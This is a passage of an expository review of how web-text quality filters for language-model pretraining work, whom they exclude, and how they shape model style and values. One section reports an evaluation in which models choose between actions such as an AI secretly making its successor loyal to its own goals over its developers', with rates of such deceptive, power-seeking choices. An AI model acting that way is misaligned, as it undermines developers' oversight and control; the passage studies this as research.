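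The researchers also kept the top 10% of pages in each language, which sensibly prevents a filter from discarding nearly all of one language because its scores run low. Any unfairness must therefore be in which pages are kept within each language, and the paper doesn't report which topics, regions or kinds of author made up the chosen 10%.

One comparison does hint at a drawback. When the adapted network was trained only on English pages, its model scored 59.3% on CulturalBench, 2.3 points below the model from the version trained on all the languages. Each had only one training run, so the gap could be chance, but it is in the direction a critic would have predicted.

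A developer can reuse English scores without losing benchmark performance, which is useful for languages that have nothing better. But readers in those languages might not have chosen the same pages.

Turki and colleagues treat quality as measurable rather than a matter of taste, and define it as how much a text tells the reader and how sound its reasoning is. Their results give this view some support. They trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking closely matched that of a classifier trained on French (a correlation of 0.88), and a model trained on its selection did slightly better on average. But both classifiers learned from the same family of exam questions, instructions and chat data in different languages, and the group acknowledges that it can't tell whether they recognize something about meaning or only the formatting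 of those sources. Either way, both those who think quality is universal and those who think one group's preferences are spreading would expect a standard to transfer well between languages.

The same description of quality can also favor different topics when different projects apply it. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* applied FineWeb-Edu's scale of educational value to Romanian pages. Food and dining made up about the same share of the unfiltered text in Romanian and English, but filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The filtered Romanian text also had a smaller share of science than the filtered English text. The Romanian project used a different judging model, a different classifier and a stricter threshold of 3.5, any of which could explain the differences.

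### Are the discarded pages less useful?

Developers can accept these figures and still defend their filters, because they are choosing text to train a model and have no duty to keep equal shares of everyone's pages. A model loses little by missing a home inspector's site that mostly lists prices and a phone number. Lucy and colleagues also point out that people may not want their writing in a training set, because of copyright or because nobody asked them.

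The developers' reply, that some kinds of page are kept more often because they are more useful, is an empirical claim, and Wettig and colleagues came closest to testing it. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pages drawn at random but in the same proportions of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's selection. It averaged 53.8 on nine tests, compared with 51.6 for unfiltered text and 54.2 for FineWeb-Edu's own selection. Most of the filter's benefit therefore came from the topics and formats it favored. This supports the developers on those nine tests, where a mix with more science and fewer shopping pages improved the average score.

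It is less helpful as a defense of discarding one author and keeping another who writes about the same thing in the same format. Within those groups, choosing pages at random did nearly as well as choosing the highest-scoring ones. (The DCLM classifier was different. Its proportions alone recovered only about a third of its gain, so it was finding something of value in particular pages.)

The group then set its own quotas for topics and formats, based on small experiments that predicted which mix would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag. Within each quota, it took the pages with the highest FineWeb-Edu scores. The average across nine tests rose from 54.2 to 56.2. Part of that gain was expected because the quotas were tuned for two of the tests, but the other seven improved by an average of 1.6 points. With the same quotas and randomly chosen pages, the average was 54.6, so selecting pages by educational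 score still helped.

This is evidence against the strong form of the developers' reply. A single threshold for the whole web discarded some kinds of writing that would have improved the model on the developers' own kind of test. On HellaSwag, FineWeb-Edu's selection had left the model 1.5 points worse than unfiltered text, and the quotas turned this into a gain of 5 points. The best mix also depended heavily on the test. For MMLU it was weighted toward science, history and health, and for HellaSwag toward tutorials and pages about homes, hobbies, fashion and beauty. Gopher's rules had removed 47% of pages from one group of fashion sites in *AboutMe*, compared with 19% from legal sites. Many of the fashion pages were probably product listings, but the HellaSwag result contradicts any general claim that such subjects are less useful.

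None of these quotas was set for a community. Wettig and colleagues adjusted the share of hobby pages, not the share of pages by rural writers or speakers of African American Language, and they chose the amounts to raise test scores. To answer the question for a particular group, a developer would need to train two models on the same number of tokens, one with the ordinary selection and one with the threshold lowered for that group until its retention rate matched everyone else's. Because the dialect labels were often wrong, people from the group should check that the added pages are theirs.

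The developer would then test both models on general tasks and on new writing and questions from the group. If the added pages improved neither result, excluding them was right. If they improved results on the group's material without harming performance on general tasks, the filter had excluded useful text. If they improved the former but harmed the latter, the result would be harder to interpret, because the developer would have to decide how much each matters, which usefulness for training can't determine.

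The amount of the group's text already in the collection also matters. An extra thousand pages may benefit a variety of English that makes up 0.0009% of the documents more than they would benefit encyclopedia prose. A filter that scores each page by itself cannot take this into account.

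## What do models trained on the selected text come to prefer?

A model learns only from the pages that a filter keeps, so a model trained on textbook-like pages might come to prefer textbook-like writing. "Prefer" can mean four things here. The model may give such writing a higher probability, write that way when nobody has asked for a particular style, or score such writing higher when a developer uses it as a judge. It may also hold certain values, meaning that it consistently favours some choices over others when it gives advice or acts.

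How well a model predicts a kind of text, how highly it rates that text and whether it writes that way need separate evidence. A model trained on a lot of abuse will predict abuse well, but may also be better at recognising it and marking it down. DeepSeek R1 gave literary prose high marks in Moëll's tests. But Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Narrative Flattening* that the finished version of a different model, OLMo 32B, wrote stories closer in style to amateur fiction than to the fiction in *The New Yorker*.

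### How a filter shifts the odds

The effect on probability follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of the crawl that one kind of text makes up, *p*kept its share of the text that passes the filter, and *r* its retention rate. Filtering multiplies *p* by *r*/*R*, where *R* is the overall retention rate. When we compare two kinds of text, *A* and *B*, *R* cancels and leaves the odds between them:

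*p*kept(*A*) / *p*kept(*B*) = [*p*(*A*) / *p*(*B*)] × [*r*(*A*) / *r*(*B*)]

Pretraining pushes a model towards this new mixture, because its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If formal and informal text start out equally common, and a filter keeps 40% of the formal text and 4% of the informal text, then formal text becomes ten times as common as informal text, and informal text falls from half of the total to one eleventh. A model that learned the filtered text perfectly would also be ten times as likely to produce formal text as informal text.

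A prompt can undo much of the filter's effect on style. Suppose a page's opening words make an informal continuation 99 times as likely as a formal one. If the filter keeps formal pages with that opening at ten times the rate of informal ones, as it does for other pages, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1, and the model will still continue informally about 91% of the time. The filter matters most when the prompt leaves the style open. If the filter removes something entirely, no prompt can restore it, because the model was never trained on it.

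The formula also implies that the share of any kind of text can grow by a factor of at most 1/*R*, because a filter can't keep more than 100% of that text. For FineWeb-Edu, which keeps 9% of FineWeb, the limit is about eleven.

Real models don't learn perfectly, and the effect on them can be larger. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a model of 160 million parameters on each of seven open web collections, using 3.2 billion tokens every time. Comparing the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models isolates the effect of the educational filter. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better:

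| Text to predict | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| FineWeb | 34.4 | 45.1 |
| C4 | 34.2 | 43.5 |
| Paloma (a mixture that includes Twitter, Reddit, code and academic text) | 54.3 | 66.3 |

On average, the FineWeb-Edu model gave each token of educational text about 22% more probability than the FineWeb model did, and each token of FineWeb about 24% less. Over 20 tokens, a 22% gain per token compounds to a factor of about 50, far above the limit of eleven for a perfect learner. This is probably because small models with short training runs are still learning the basics of each kind of text, and the FineWeb-Edu model was trained on about eleven times as much educational text as the FineWeb model. The gap should therefore narrow with larger models and longer runs.

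### Fingerprints in generated text

A model's output is sampled from its probabilities, so if formal writing is ten times as likely as informal writing, about ten outputs in eleven will be formal when the probabilities are left unadjusted. Developers often sharpen the odds by lowering a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two possible next tokens, so if one early word determines the style, ten to one becomes a hundred to one.

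Mansour and Heckel tested whether a collection of training text leaves a recognisable mark on what a model writes. To see first whether the collections themselves are recognisable, they fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter classifier on 160 million tokens from each, then tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. It sorted C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb correctly 74.8% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%, although all three come from Common Crawl and were filtered with similar rules. When the task was only to tell C4 from FineWeb, the classifier was right 87% of the time and two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time.

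Much of this fingerprint has nothing to do with quality. When Mansour and Heckel stripped line breaks, bullet points and similar formatting from C4 and FineWeb, the classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 87% to 72%. With only the frequency of each word, accuracy was 63%. The classifier could distinguish DCLM from any other collection with at least 97% accuracy, partly because DCLM's extraction program often puts blank lines between sentences. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are again the most informative pair for studying the effect of a written description, because they share the same extraction and rules. The classifier told them apart with 78% accuracy, but no classifier could reach 100% because every FineWeb-Edu page is also in FineWeb.

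The researchers then took three pretrained models, each trained on one collection (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu), and had each generate text from a single opening token. A classifier trained on the three original collections traced 89.2% of the generated texts to the right collection, almost the same as its 89.8% on real pages. Its training data contained no generated text, so it couldn't have learned to recognise the models by their quirks.

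Models also reproduce the proportions of their training mixture. Mansour and Heckel sampled from a model trained on books, code, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and a classifier assigned the samples to those sources in roughly the proportions used in training. This is good evidence that the odds derivation describes what a pretrained model writes, at least when given almost no prompt.

The researchers repeated the test on versions of the RefinedWeb and DCLM models that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, as assistants are. Accuracy fell from 97.4% before the fine-tuning to 89.1% after it, compared with 50% for guessing between the two collections, so most of the fingerprint survived. However, DCLM's blank lines may account for a good deal of this, and the test didn't include a FineWeb-Edu model. The prompt was also a single opening token rather than a user's request.

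### Post-training as a rival cause

Post-training may do more to set an assistant's default style than any filter does. Li and colleagues compared the pretrained OLMo 32B with the versions that followed each of three successive stages of post-training. They gave each version the first 40% to 90% of 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, along with smaller sets of workshop and amateur fiction, and compared its continuations with what the writers had written. All four versions share the same pretraining, so a filter can't explain the differences between them.

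| *New Yorker* stories | Human authors | Pretrained model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked by conflict | About 20% | About 47% | About 7.5% |
| Sentences marked by surprise or curiosity | About 21% | About 33% | About 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | About 29% | About 13% | About 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

OLMo's developers filter their web text, yet the pretrained model's writing was more emotional than the human authors' and far more varied in style. Its writing became flatter after pretraining. Li and colleagues also compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and post-training lowered the share of emotionally charged sentences in every case.

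Some of the first drop may reflect the prompt, because the pretrained model received only the story so far, while the later versions received an instruction to continue it. The study also measured features of the text but didn't ask readers whether they found it flat. Because it held pretraining constant, it couldn't show whether the same post-training would lead to a different style if the filter had selected different pages.

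The stories models write on request are even harder to explain by the mix of pretraining text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for a story 20,000 times, with no further guidance. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, including *Elias*, *Mara* and *keeper*. About half had a lighthouse.

"Lighthouse" appeared about 3,000 times per million words in the generated stories, but under 5 times per million in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data. The filter can't have caused this more than 600-fold difference, because the lower figure comes from text that OLMo 3 was trained on. Frequency in the post-training data doesn't explain it either. Only 3.8% of the stories there contained any of the 11 words, though the share was higher in the data for the later stages (8.0% and 10.9%) than in the example conversations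 (3.0%). Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters and towards the few safe stories left, but they haven't tested this.

Heavy formatting may also come from post-training. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, found that pretrained models don't add headings and other structural markup more often than human authors do. So a developer who thinks an assistant's prose is bland or has too many bullet points should probably look at its post-training before its pretraining filter.

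### When one model labels text for the next

A model's ratings have wider effects when they help choose another model's training text. Meta used Llama 2 to label pages for Llama 3, and Hugging Face used Llama 3 to label pages for FineWeb-Edu. This becomes a loop if a model trained on the selected pages then labels the next set.

Su and colleagues expect the loop to work as a "learned flywheel", in which better data produces better models, which then improve the data by rating pages and writing synthetic text better. This is plausible, since Apple's stronger judge did select more useful pages. But it is still a prediction, because Su and colleagues report building only one data set.

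The standard could also narrow with each round, but only if each new judge scores informal text lower than the last one did, or if the models' own writing gets into the crawl. If every generation filters a fresh crawl of human writing at the same retention rates, the odds between formal and informal text stay at ten to one.

The table below shows the second case under three assumptions: human writing is half formal and half informal, the filter always keeps formal text at ten times the rate of informal text, and each model writes in the same proportions as its training text.

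| Share of the crawl written by the previous model | Odds after one generation | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20% | 10 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 50% | 10 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| All of it | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | No limit |

A steady supply of human writing therefore stops the runaway, though not the initial shift. The second row may be close to today's web. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimated that machine-written text dominated 2.0% of the sites in Common Crawl in late 2022 and 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. The paper calls these figures lower bounds because its detector misses text from the newest models. The estimates cover only English sites with at least 15 pages of sufficient prose, and the share of words may differ from the share of sites. Every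 page counted had also passed a set of rules for cleaning training data, so rules of that kind won't keep this text out.

Learned filters may favour machine-written text. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, pages received higher average scores from all three classifiers after a language model rewrote them in Wikipedia's style. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a FineWeb-Edu classifier scored some generated text above genuine web text, possibly because most of the generated text was written as technical documentation. *GneissWeb* (2025) builds in the preference by training one of its classifiers to recognise good text from a mixture of synthetic documents and pages that a language model had rated as highly educational. But learned filters don't accept all machine-written text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the DCLM classifier caught some machine-made junk that had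 passed every surface rule. If these classifiers do keep machine-written pages at a higher rate, such pages will make up a larger share of the training text than of the crawl, and the feedback loop will strengthen faster than the table suggests.

In experiments on models that learn from model-written text, the choice of filter affected how many rare words survived. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained chains of very simple models, each on text generated by the one before, starting from a book by Darwin. After 12 generations without a filter, the training text retained 20% of its original rare words. When a filter kept the output that looked most probable by comparison with a held-back part of the book, only 2% remained. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56%, but the resulting model predicted human writing worse than the one trained without a filter. With 30%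 fresh human text in each generation and no filter, 75% of the rare words survived and prediction suffered much less.

*No Model Required* (2026) found similar evidence in language models fine-tuned repeatedly on their own output. A filter based on the model's own probabilities had no significant effect on diversity, but one based on the unpredictability of the text itself preserved much more of it. The mathematical analysis in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) found that more human curation steadily improves a single model that trains on its own output, but can help or harm when several models train on one another's. These results show how repeated training could narrow a model's output, but none of these filters used a written description of quality, so we can't infer whether filtering for "educational value" would have that effect.

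The odds would also grow if judges became harsher, which would happen if training on mostly formal text made a model rate informal text lower. Moëll found a hint of something similar. He wrote five passages in the styles of famous authors but on new subjects, and over repeated runs R1 gave them an average of 7.8 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the originals. R1 may have rated the originals higher because they were in its training data but, as Moëll says, his imitations were also worse. A proper test would train two judges on different selections of pages, then have them rate the same pages using the same description.

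### From pretraining text to values

Values are the hardest of the four to connect to a filter, because a model can predict sermons, insults or legal advice without acting on any of them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pretraining text affects how a model behaves at all. It compares four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed only in what it contained about AI systems. All four trained on 500 billion tokens from the DCLM collection, then on 50 billion tokens chosen for length or quality, half of them also from DCLM.

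The group then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the pretrained models, prompted to respond as an AI assistant, chose the bad action. The synthetic documents used for the last two rows covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but the group wrote none for the second set.

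| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the closest to a quality filter. A list of blocked terms flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, and removing that text lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. FineWeb-Edu's filter discards ten times as much, but its developers tested the effect on benchmarks, not on conduct. The blocked text and the test questions were also both about AI, so there is less reason to expect a filter for school lessons to affect the answers as directly.

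All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the one trained with extra text about good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. This difference was smaller than before post-training. The model trained with extra text about bad behaviour unexpectedly did better than the one trained on ordinary text. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a filter's effect on a model will keep the same direction after post-training.

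These results are also evidence against the idea that post-training simply overwrites earlier training, but they don't settle which stage matters more. Most of the group's post-training data was unrelated to safety, and the safety examples focused on toxic or dangerous requests, not the deception and power-seeking in the scenarios. More relevant examples might have closed the gap. The questions are also limited, because a choice between two written options shows which one the model rates as more likely for an AI assistant, which is closer to assigning a probability than to holding a value.

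*Value Drifts* (2025) finds that post-training on preferred and rejected answers can reshape the values a model expresses when the two sets of answers convey clearly different values, and that the result depends on the training algorithm. The study deliberately leaves out pretraining, so it can't compare the effects of the two stages. The stages may also interact. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) argues that the last part of pretraining affects how later training changes a model, and tests this by measuring how easily the model stops refusing harmful requests. If so, models pretrained on differently filtered data might look alike before post-training and differ after it.

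No published experiment seems to have varied only the quality description and then measured the values of the resulting models. Such an experiment would apply clearly different descriptions to the same crawl, using the same judging model. For example, one filter could select school lessons, another practical household help, and a third first-hand accounts of people's lives. Each filter would keep the same number of tokens, and a random sample of the same size would be the baseline.

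Subject matter would be a confound, since the school selection would have more text about planets and the household selection more about plumbing. Researchers could control for this by training a second set of models on data with fixed proportions of topics and formats, as Wettig and colleagues did, so that the descriptions affected only which pages were kept within each topic and format.

The researchers would test every model before and after identical post-training. They would measure the probability it gave to the same passage in two styles, the style it used when nobody specified one, and how it graded pairs of texts with the same content. To test values, they would use dilemmas unrelated to prose, such as whether to report a friend's small fraud, and have the models choose between options, answer freely, and act in simulated tasks. Repeating everything with a second post-training recipe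 would show whether the answers to the dilemmas varied mainly with the recipe, which would make post-training the main cause, or with the description, which would point to the filter.

A large developer has enough compute to do this. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so training two models on each of four selections would take about 160,000, or 4% of the GPU-hours that Reflection used to pretrain Beam. Using each finished model as the judging model for one more round of filtering would also show whether the labelling loop narrows the standard.

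## Would several descriptions, or none, be better than one?

A developer who distrusts any single description of quality can rate pages on several criteria, run small training experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to use, or drop the description and keep the text that improves results on a chosen test. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with modest gains. Somebody still has to decide what matters, but they do so by choosing a set of weights, a mixture or a test instead of by wording a prompt.

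### Four questions instead of one

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 judge which of two texts had the more polished and beautiful style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which took more expertise to understand.

The team used comparisons because GPT-3.5 was better at comparing texts than at marking them. They ranked ten documents by style, and GPT-3.5 agreed with their order on about 90% of pairs when it compared documents and about 80% when it marked each one out of ten. The test was very small, but research on essay marking has also found that people are more consistent when they compare.

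Nobody can compare every web page with every other, so the comparisons have to become scores. QuRating uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for rating competitors from the results of their matches. If texts *A* and *B* have ratings *s*A and *s*B, then:

P(GPT-3.5 prefers *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*B − *s*A))

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The team collected GPT-3.5's choices on 250,000 pairs for each quality, showing each pair in both orders because the order tends to bias models' choices. It then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to rate single texts so that the gaps between ratings matched GPT-3.5's choices as closely as possible. The trained model agreed with over 93% of the choices held back from training.

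The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 10 to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, and the ratings have no natural pass mark. A 3 under FineWeb-Edu's prompt at least refers to a level on a written scale, whereas a QuRating score of 3 means only that a text tends to win comparisons with other texts in the same collection.

Wettig and colleagues therefore drew pages at random, with a probability proportional to e^(*s*/*τ*), where *s* is the page's rating, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At their preferred setting of *τ* = 2, a page one standard deviation above average was about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average page. They chose 30 billion tokens this way from 260 billion and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on them. Selecting for educational value raised the average on ten tests from 45.0 to 46.7. Selecting for facts resulted in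 an average of 46.2, expertise 46.0 and style 45.0. A mixture of pages chosen by all four criteria averaged 45.7, lower than selecting for educational value, facts or expertise alone.

The separate ratings showed that text low in facts or in required expertise improved results on all three commonsense tests, which an educational score alone would have hidden.

The team also rated the websites in *AboutMe*, whose own experiments had not tested a filter built from a written description. With 10% of pages kept overall, selection for educational value kept 20% of speech-language pathologists' pages and 6% of rappers'. Selection for required expertise kept 24% of postdoctoral researchers' pages and 6% of florists'. Rappers were among the five least-kept roles on three of the four criteria, so adding criteria doesn't necessarily help a group that one criterion excludes. These gaps are fairly small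 because the random draw still keeps some lower-rated pages. Keeping only the highest-rated pages made the gaps much larger.

### Learning the weights

The equal mixture gave a quarter of its space to text chosen for style, which had done nothing for test scores. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, let experiments set the shares. They gave each page 25 scores: 11 counts of surface features, three measures of resemblance to books, Wikipedia or mathematical text, and 11 ratings from trained models, including FineWeb-Edu's classifier and all four of QuRating's ratings. The weights came from this procedure:

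1. Draw 25 random weights and give each page the total *Q*(*x*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*q*ⱼ(*x*), where *q*ⱼ(*x*) is its score on measure *j*.
2. Train a tiny model (18 million parameters) on the pages with the highest totals, and measure its loss on a fixed validation set.
3. Repeat this 256 times with new weights, and fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights.
4. Use the regression to search many more combinations, and average the most promising ones.

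Educational value got the largest weight (5.64%) and writing style the smallest (0.05%). The share of words that contain no letters, which a person would be unlikely to mention in a description of good text, tied for second with FineWeb-Edu's score. Of the 25 weights, 22 were between 3.7% and 5.6%, close to the 4% that equal weighting would give. Yet the learned weights beat a plain average of the scores by more than two points. Most of that gain presumably came from giving the other three scores almost no weight, unless the two calculations scaled the raw scores differently.

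Choosing the validation set is now part of the value judgement. If the set consisted of sermons, the same procedure would favour whichever scores helped a model predict sermons.

The 256 small runs took less than 1% of the compute needed to pretrain a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. Calculating the scores took about 1.4 times as much compute as that pretraining run, although other developers can reuse the scores.

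### Asking a model what helps it learn

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, wanted criteria that depended less on human intuition. They took the 2% of texts that a language model predicted best and the 2% it predicted worst, and asked GPT-4 to explain why they were easy or hard to predict. They used its explanations to develop 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, creativity and consistent style, and added an overall score.

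The procedure doesn't show which criteria benefit models' performance, although Peng and colleagues describe it as having models identify these criteria themselves. GPT-4 was explaining why a text might be hard to predict, which can be true of both a brilliant poem and a corrupted file. The finished ratings also had only weak to moderate correlations with how predictable a text was. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that their criteria are new, but it could equally mean that GPT-4's explanations were wrong.

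Models trained on the selected text did perform better, whatever the explanation. All the models below had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens, but the tests differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Work | Random selection | Best single criterion | Criteria combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | 45.0 | Educational value, 46.7 | Mixture of four, 45.7 |
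| Zhuang and colleagues | 43.8 | QuRating's educational value, 46.2 | Plain average of 25, 44.7; learned weights, 47.0 |
| Peng and colleagues | 44.9 | Consistent style, 48.7 | Overall score, 49.1 |

Combining criteria beat the best single criterion in two cases, by less than a point each time. DataMan's winning overall score is still a single number from a single judge, GPT-4. It weighed the criteria itself, and no one can look up the weights it used. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the overall-score model trained on randomly chosen pages with a score of 5, while the others trained on the top-rated pages for one criterion.

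Style was nearly worthless as a criterion in QuRating and Meta-rater, but it was the best of DataMan's 13 separate criteria. This is probably because QuRating's criterion was polished and beautiful writing, while DataMan's was consistent writing. Even when quality is split into several criteria, people can still disagree about how to word each one.

The two projects also got different results from strict selection. In QuRating, training on only the text with the highest educational ratings lowered the average to 40.2, well below random selection. When Peng and colleagues repeated that comparison on a larger collection, strict selection scored 46.7, the same as gentle selection.

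### Nine scores, one judge

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuraWeb* that filters with a single objective narrow the range of text and exclude rare knowledge. Their collection, built at the Chinese company Meituan, uses nine scores, including coherence, logic, knowledge and practical helpfulness. GPT-4o supplied the training ratings for all nine, and correlations between pairs of scores were as high as 0.69.

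If GPT-4o marks down dialect, it may do so on every criterion at once. Suppose each score is the page's true merit on that criterion, plus a bias *b* that the judge applies throughout, plus a random error. Then:

average score = average merit + *b* + average random error

Averaging more criteria reduces the random error but does not change the judging model's bias, *b*. Using a different judging model for some criteria would help if its biases differ from the first model's, and Nemotron-CC's combined classifiers had that advantage.

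*Introspective X Training* (2026) used one model to rate documents on five criteria and then give an overall score. In discussing program code, the paper acknowledges that the instructions "likely [conflate] conventionality with quality", because tidy boilerplate got high ratings. Five criteria didn't prevent this, since none was written with code in mind.

Choosing how to combine scores is also a judgement. CuraWeb combines its writing scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A page with 5 for logic and 1 for coherence has an ordinary mean of 3 but a harmonic mean of about 1.7. CuraWeb adds up the content scores, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Before combining scores, it discards any page below a minimum on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which removes about a third of the remaining documents. A diary entry that breaks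 off halfway could fail on completeness alone, however good the rest was. Adding criteria can therefore make a filter more likely to reject unusual writing.

CuraWeb's 3-billion-parameter test models outscored models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. But Li and colleagues also changed the surface rules and the way they removed duplicates, so the nine scores can't be credited with the whole gain.

### Eighteen labels and no verdict

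Idahl and colleagues make the fullest case against a single score. A legal analysis can contain careful reasoning and still get a low educational score because it isn't written as a lesson. A page that teaches something well may also be out of date, contain someone's personal details or exist mainly to sell a product. A developer who sees only the score can't tell which of these properties it reflects or filter for one without the others.

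To check this, the group labelled 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality grades. Higher grades were better on average, but even the top grade included heavy marketing and pages with very little information.

Their model, propella-1, labels each page on 18 properties, such as reasoning depth, commercial bias, intended audience and country, and gives no overall rating. One user might keep pages with deep reasoning and no personal data, while another might look for simple pages about a particular country. The group has released labels for more than three billion documents, so both users could start filtering without running a model to label pages.

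But users can choose only among the listed properties, which don't include factual accuracy. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, about 8,000 words long, reflect one team's choices. They checked the labels against those of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, but had not yet tested whether filtering with the labels improves a trained model. Detailed labels also take more compute. At the reported speed of about 10 GPU-hours per million documents, labelling 20 billion documents would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, while FineWeb-Edu's classifier took 6,000 GPU-hours to score all of FineWeb.

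### Letting small runs set the mixture

A threshold excludes every page that scores below it. Marin's pipeline instead sorts pages into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands, and learns what share of the training data each group should have. According to Held, the cut-offs between bands differ for code, prose and mathematics, so a program can reach a high band without reading like an essay.

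Each of the thousand or so small training runs used a different mixture of these groups. A regression fitted to the results predicts benchmark performance from the mixture:

predicted performance = *f*(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*₂₀₀)

Here *w*₁ is the share of training text drawn from the first group, and so on. The team uses the predictions to choose the final shares. If models do better with some text from the lowest band, the final mix can include some. The pipeline still uses the quality score to help group pages, but it no longer keeps or removes a page based on that score alone.

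Benchmark results determine the mixture instead, so leaked answers could distort it by making the groups of documents that contain them look useful. Marin removed 13.7 billion tokens by dropping every document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark answer.

The method also relies heavily on small runs. A thousand runs for 200 shares is only about five per share, and each result has some noise. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) found that, for the same budget, trial models with 2 billion parameters led to worse mixtures than those with 8 billion. Adding more groups makes the search harder. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting text by quality, knowledge density, difficulty, style and subject. If Marin added three levels of density and three of difficulty, its 200 groups would become 1,800.

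*Olmo 3* describes a compromise in which the developers set each of 24 topics' share of the training data, then repeated the best text within each topic up to seven times and discarded the lowest-scoring 40%. This method ranks gardening pages against other gardening pages instead of against physics lectures, but it still removes the worst-scoring ones.

Marin's 535-billion-parameter model finished pretraining on November 5, 2026. The chart of the run in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) shows two changes to the data mix, so the developers adjusted the proportions during training.

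### Keeping whatever helps on a test

A filter can also select pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, without a description of good text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one such method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). BETR converts benchmark questions and a sample of web pages into embeddings, scores each sampled page by how close it is to the questions, and trains a classifier to predict those scores for the rest of the collection.

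There were more than 14,000 benchmark examples, and a page reached the top 10% only if it ranked in the top 0.002% for at least one of them. One very close match could therefore be enough, so pages on obscure subjects could qualify. Even the best matches were only moderately similar to the questions, so the method mostly finds related text rather than copies.

*OPUS* (2026) applies the idea during training. It collects 30 million tokens of pretraining text that resembles a benchmark, and at each step favours text that would update the model in the same direction as that sample would.

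In these methods, the test sets the standard of quality. If a developer replaces a science exam with a test of writing condolence letters, the same program will keep different pages. A developer with several tests must also decide how much each one counts. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which ranks pages by the parts of a model they activate, gives each test an equal share of the text.

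*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) shows that scores on the tests a filter targets can miss larger differences on other tests. It compared BETR with a rival filter aimed at the same seven tests, using models of 1.34 billion parameters and pages from FineWeb-Edu. The rival led by 61.9 to 60.6 on those seven tests and by 55.1 to 52.9 on all eleven. These averages imply scores of about 43.4 and 39.5 on the four tests that neither filter targeted, a lead of about four points, compared with about one on the targeted tests.

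### The case for a single description

| Approach | Who or what sets the standard | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| One description, as in FineWeb-Edu | The prompt's authors, the judging model and the threshold | A prompt of about 350 words |
| Learned weights, as in Meta-rater | The authors of the criteria and the validation set | The prompts and 25 weights |
| Labels, as in propella-1 | The authors of the labels and each user | About 8,000 words of instructions and the user's own rule |
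| Learned mixture, as in Marin | The quality scorer, the topics and the benchmarks | The code and the results of the small runs |
| Test-driven selection, as in BETR | The authors of the test | Thousands of test questions |

A single description is easy to criticize. Anyone can read FineWeb-Edu's prompt in two minutes and object that it was written for small children. A weight of 4.93% on words without letters is much harder to object to, because nobody chose that number for a reason a critic could dispute. A single description also takes little compute to change. By the earlier estimates, relabelling 460,000 pages and rescoring all of FineWeb would take a little over 6,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of what Reflection used to pretrain Beam.

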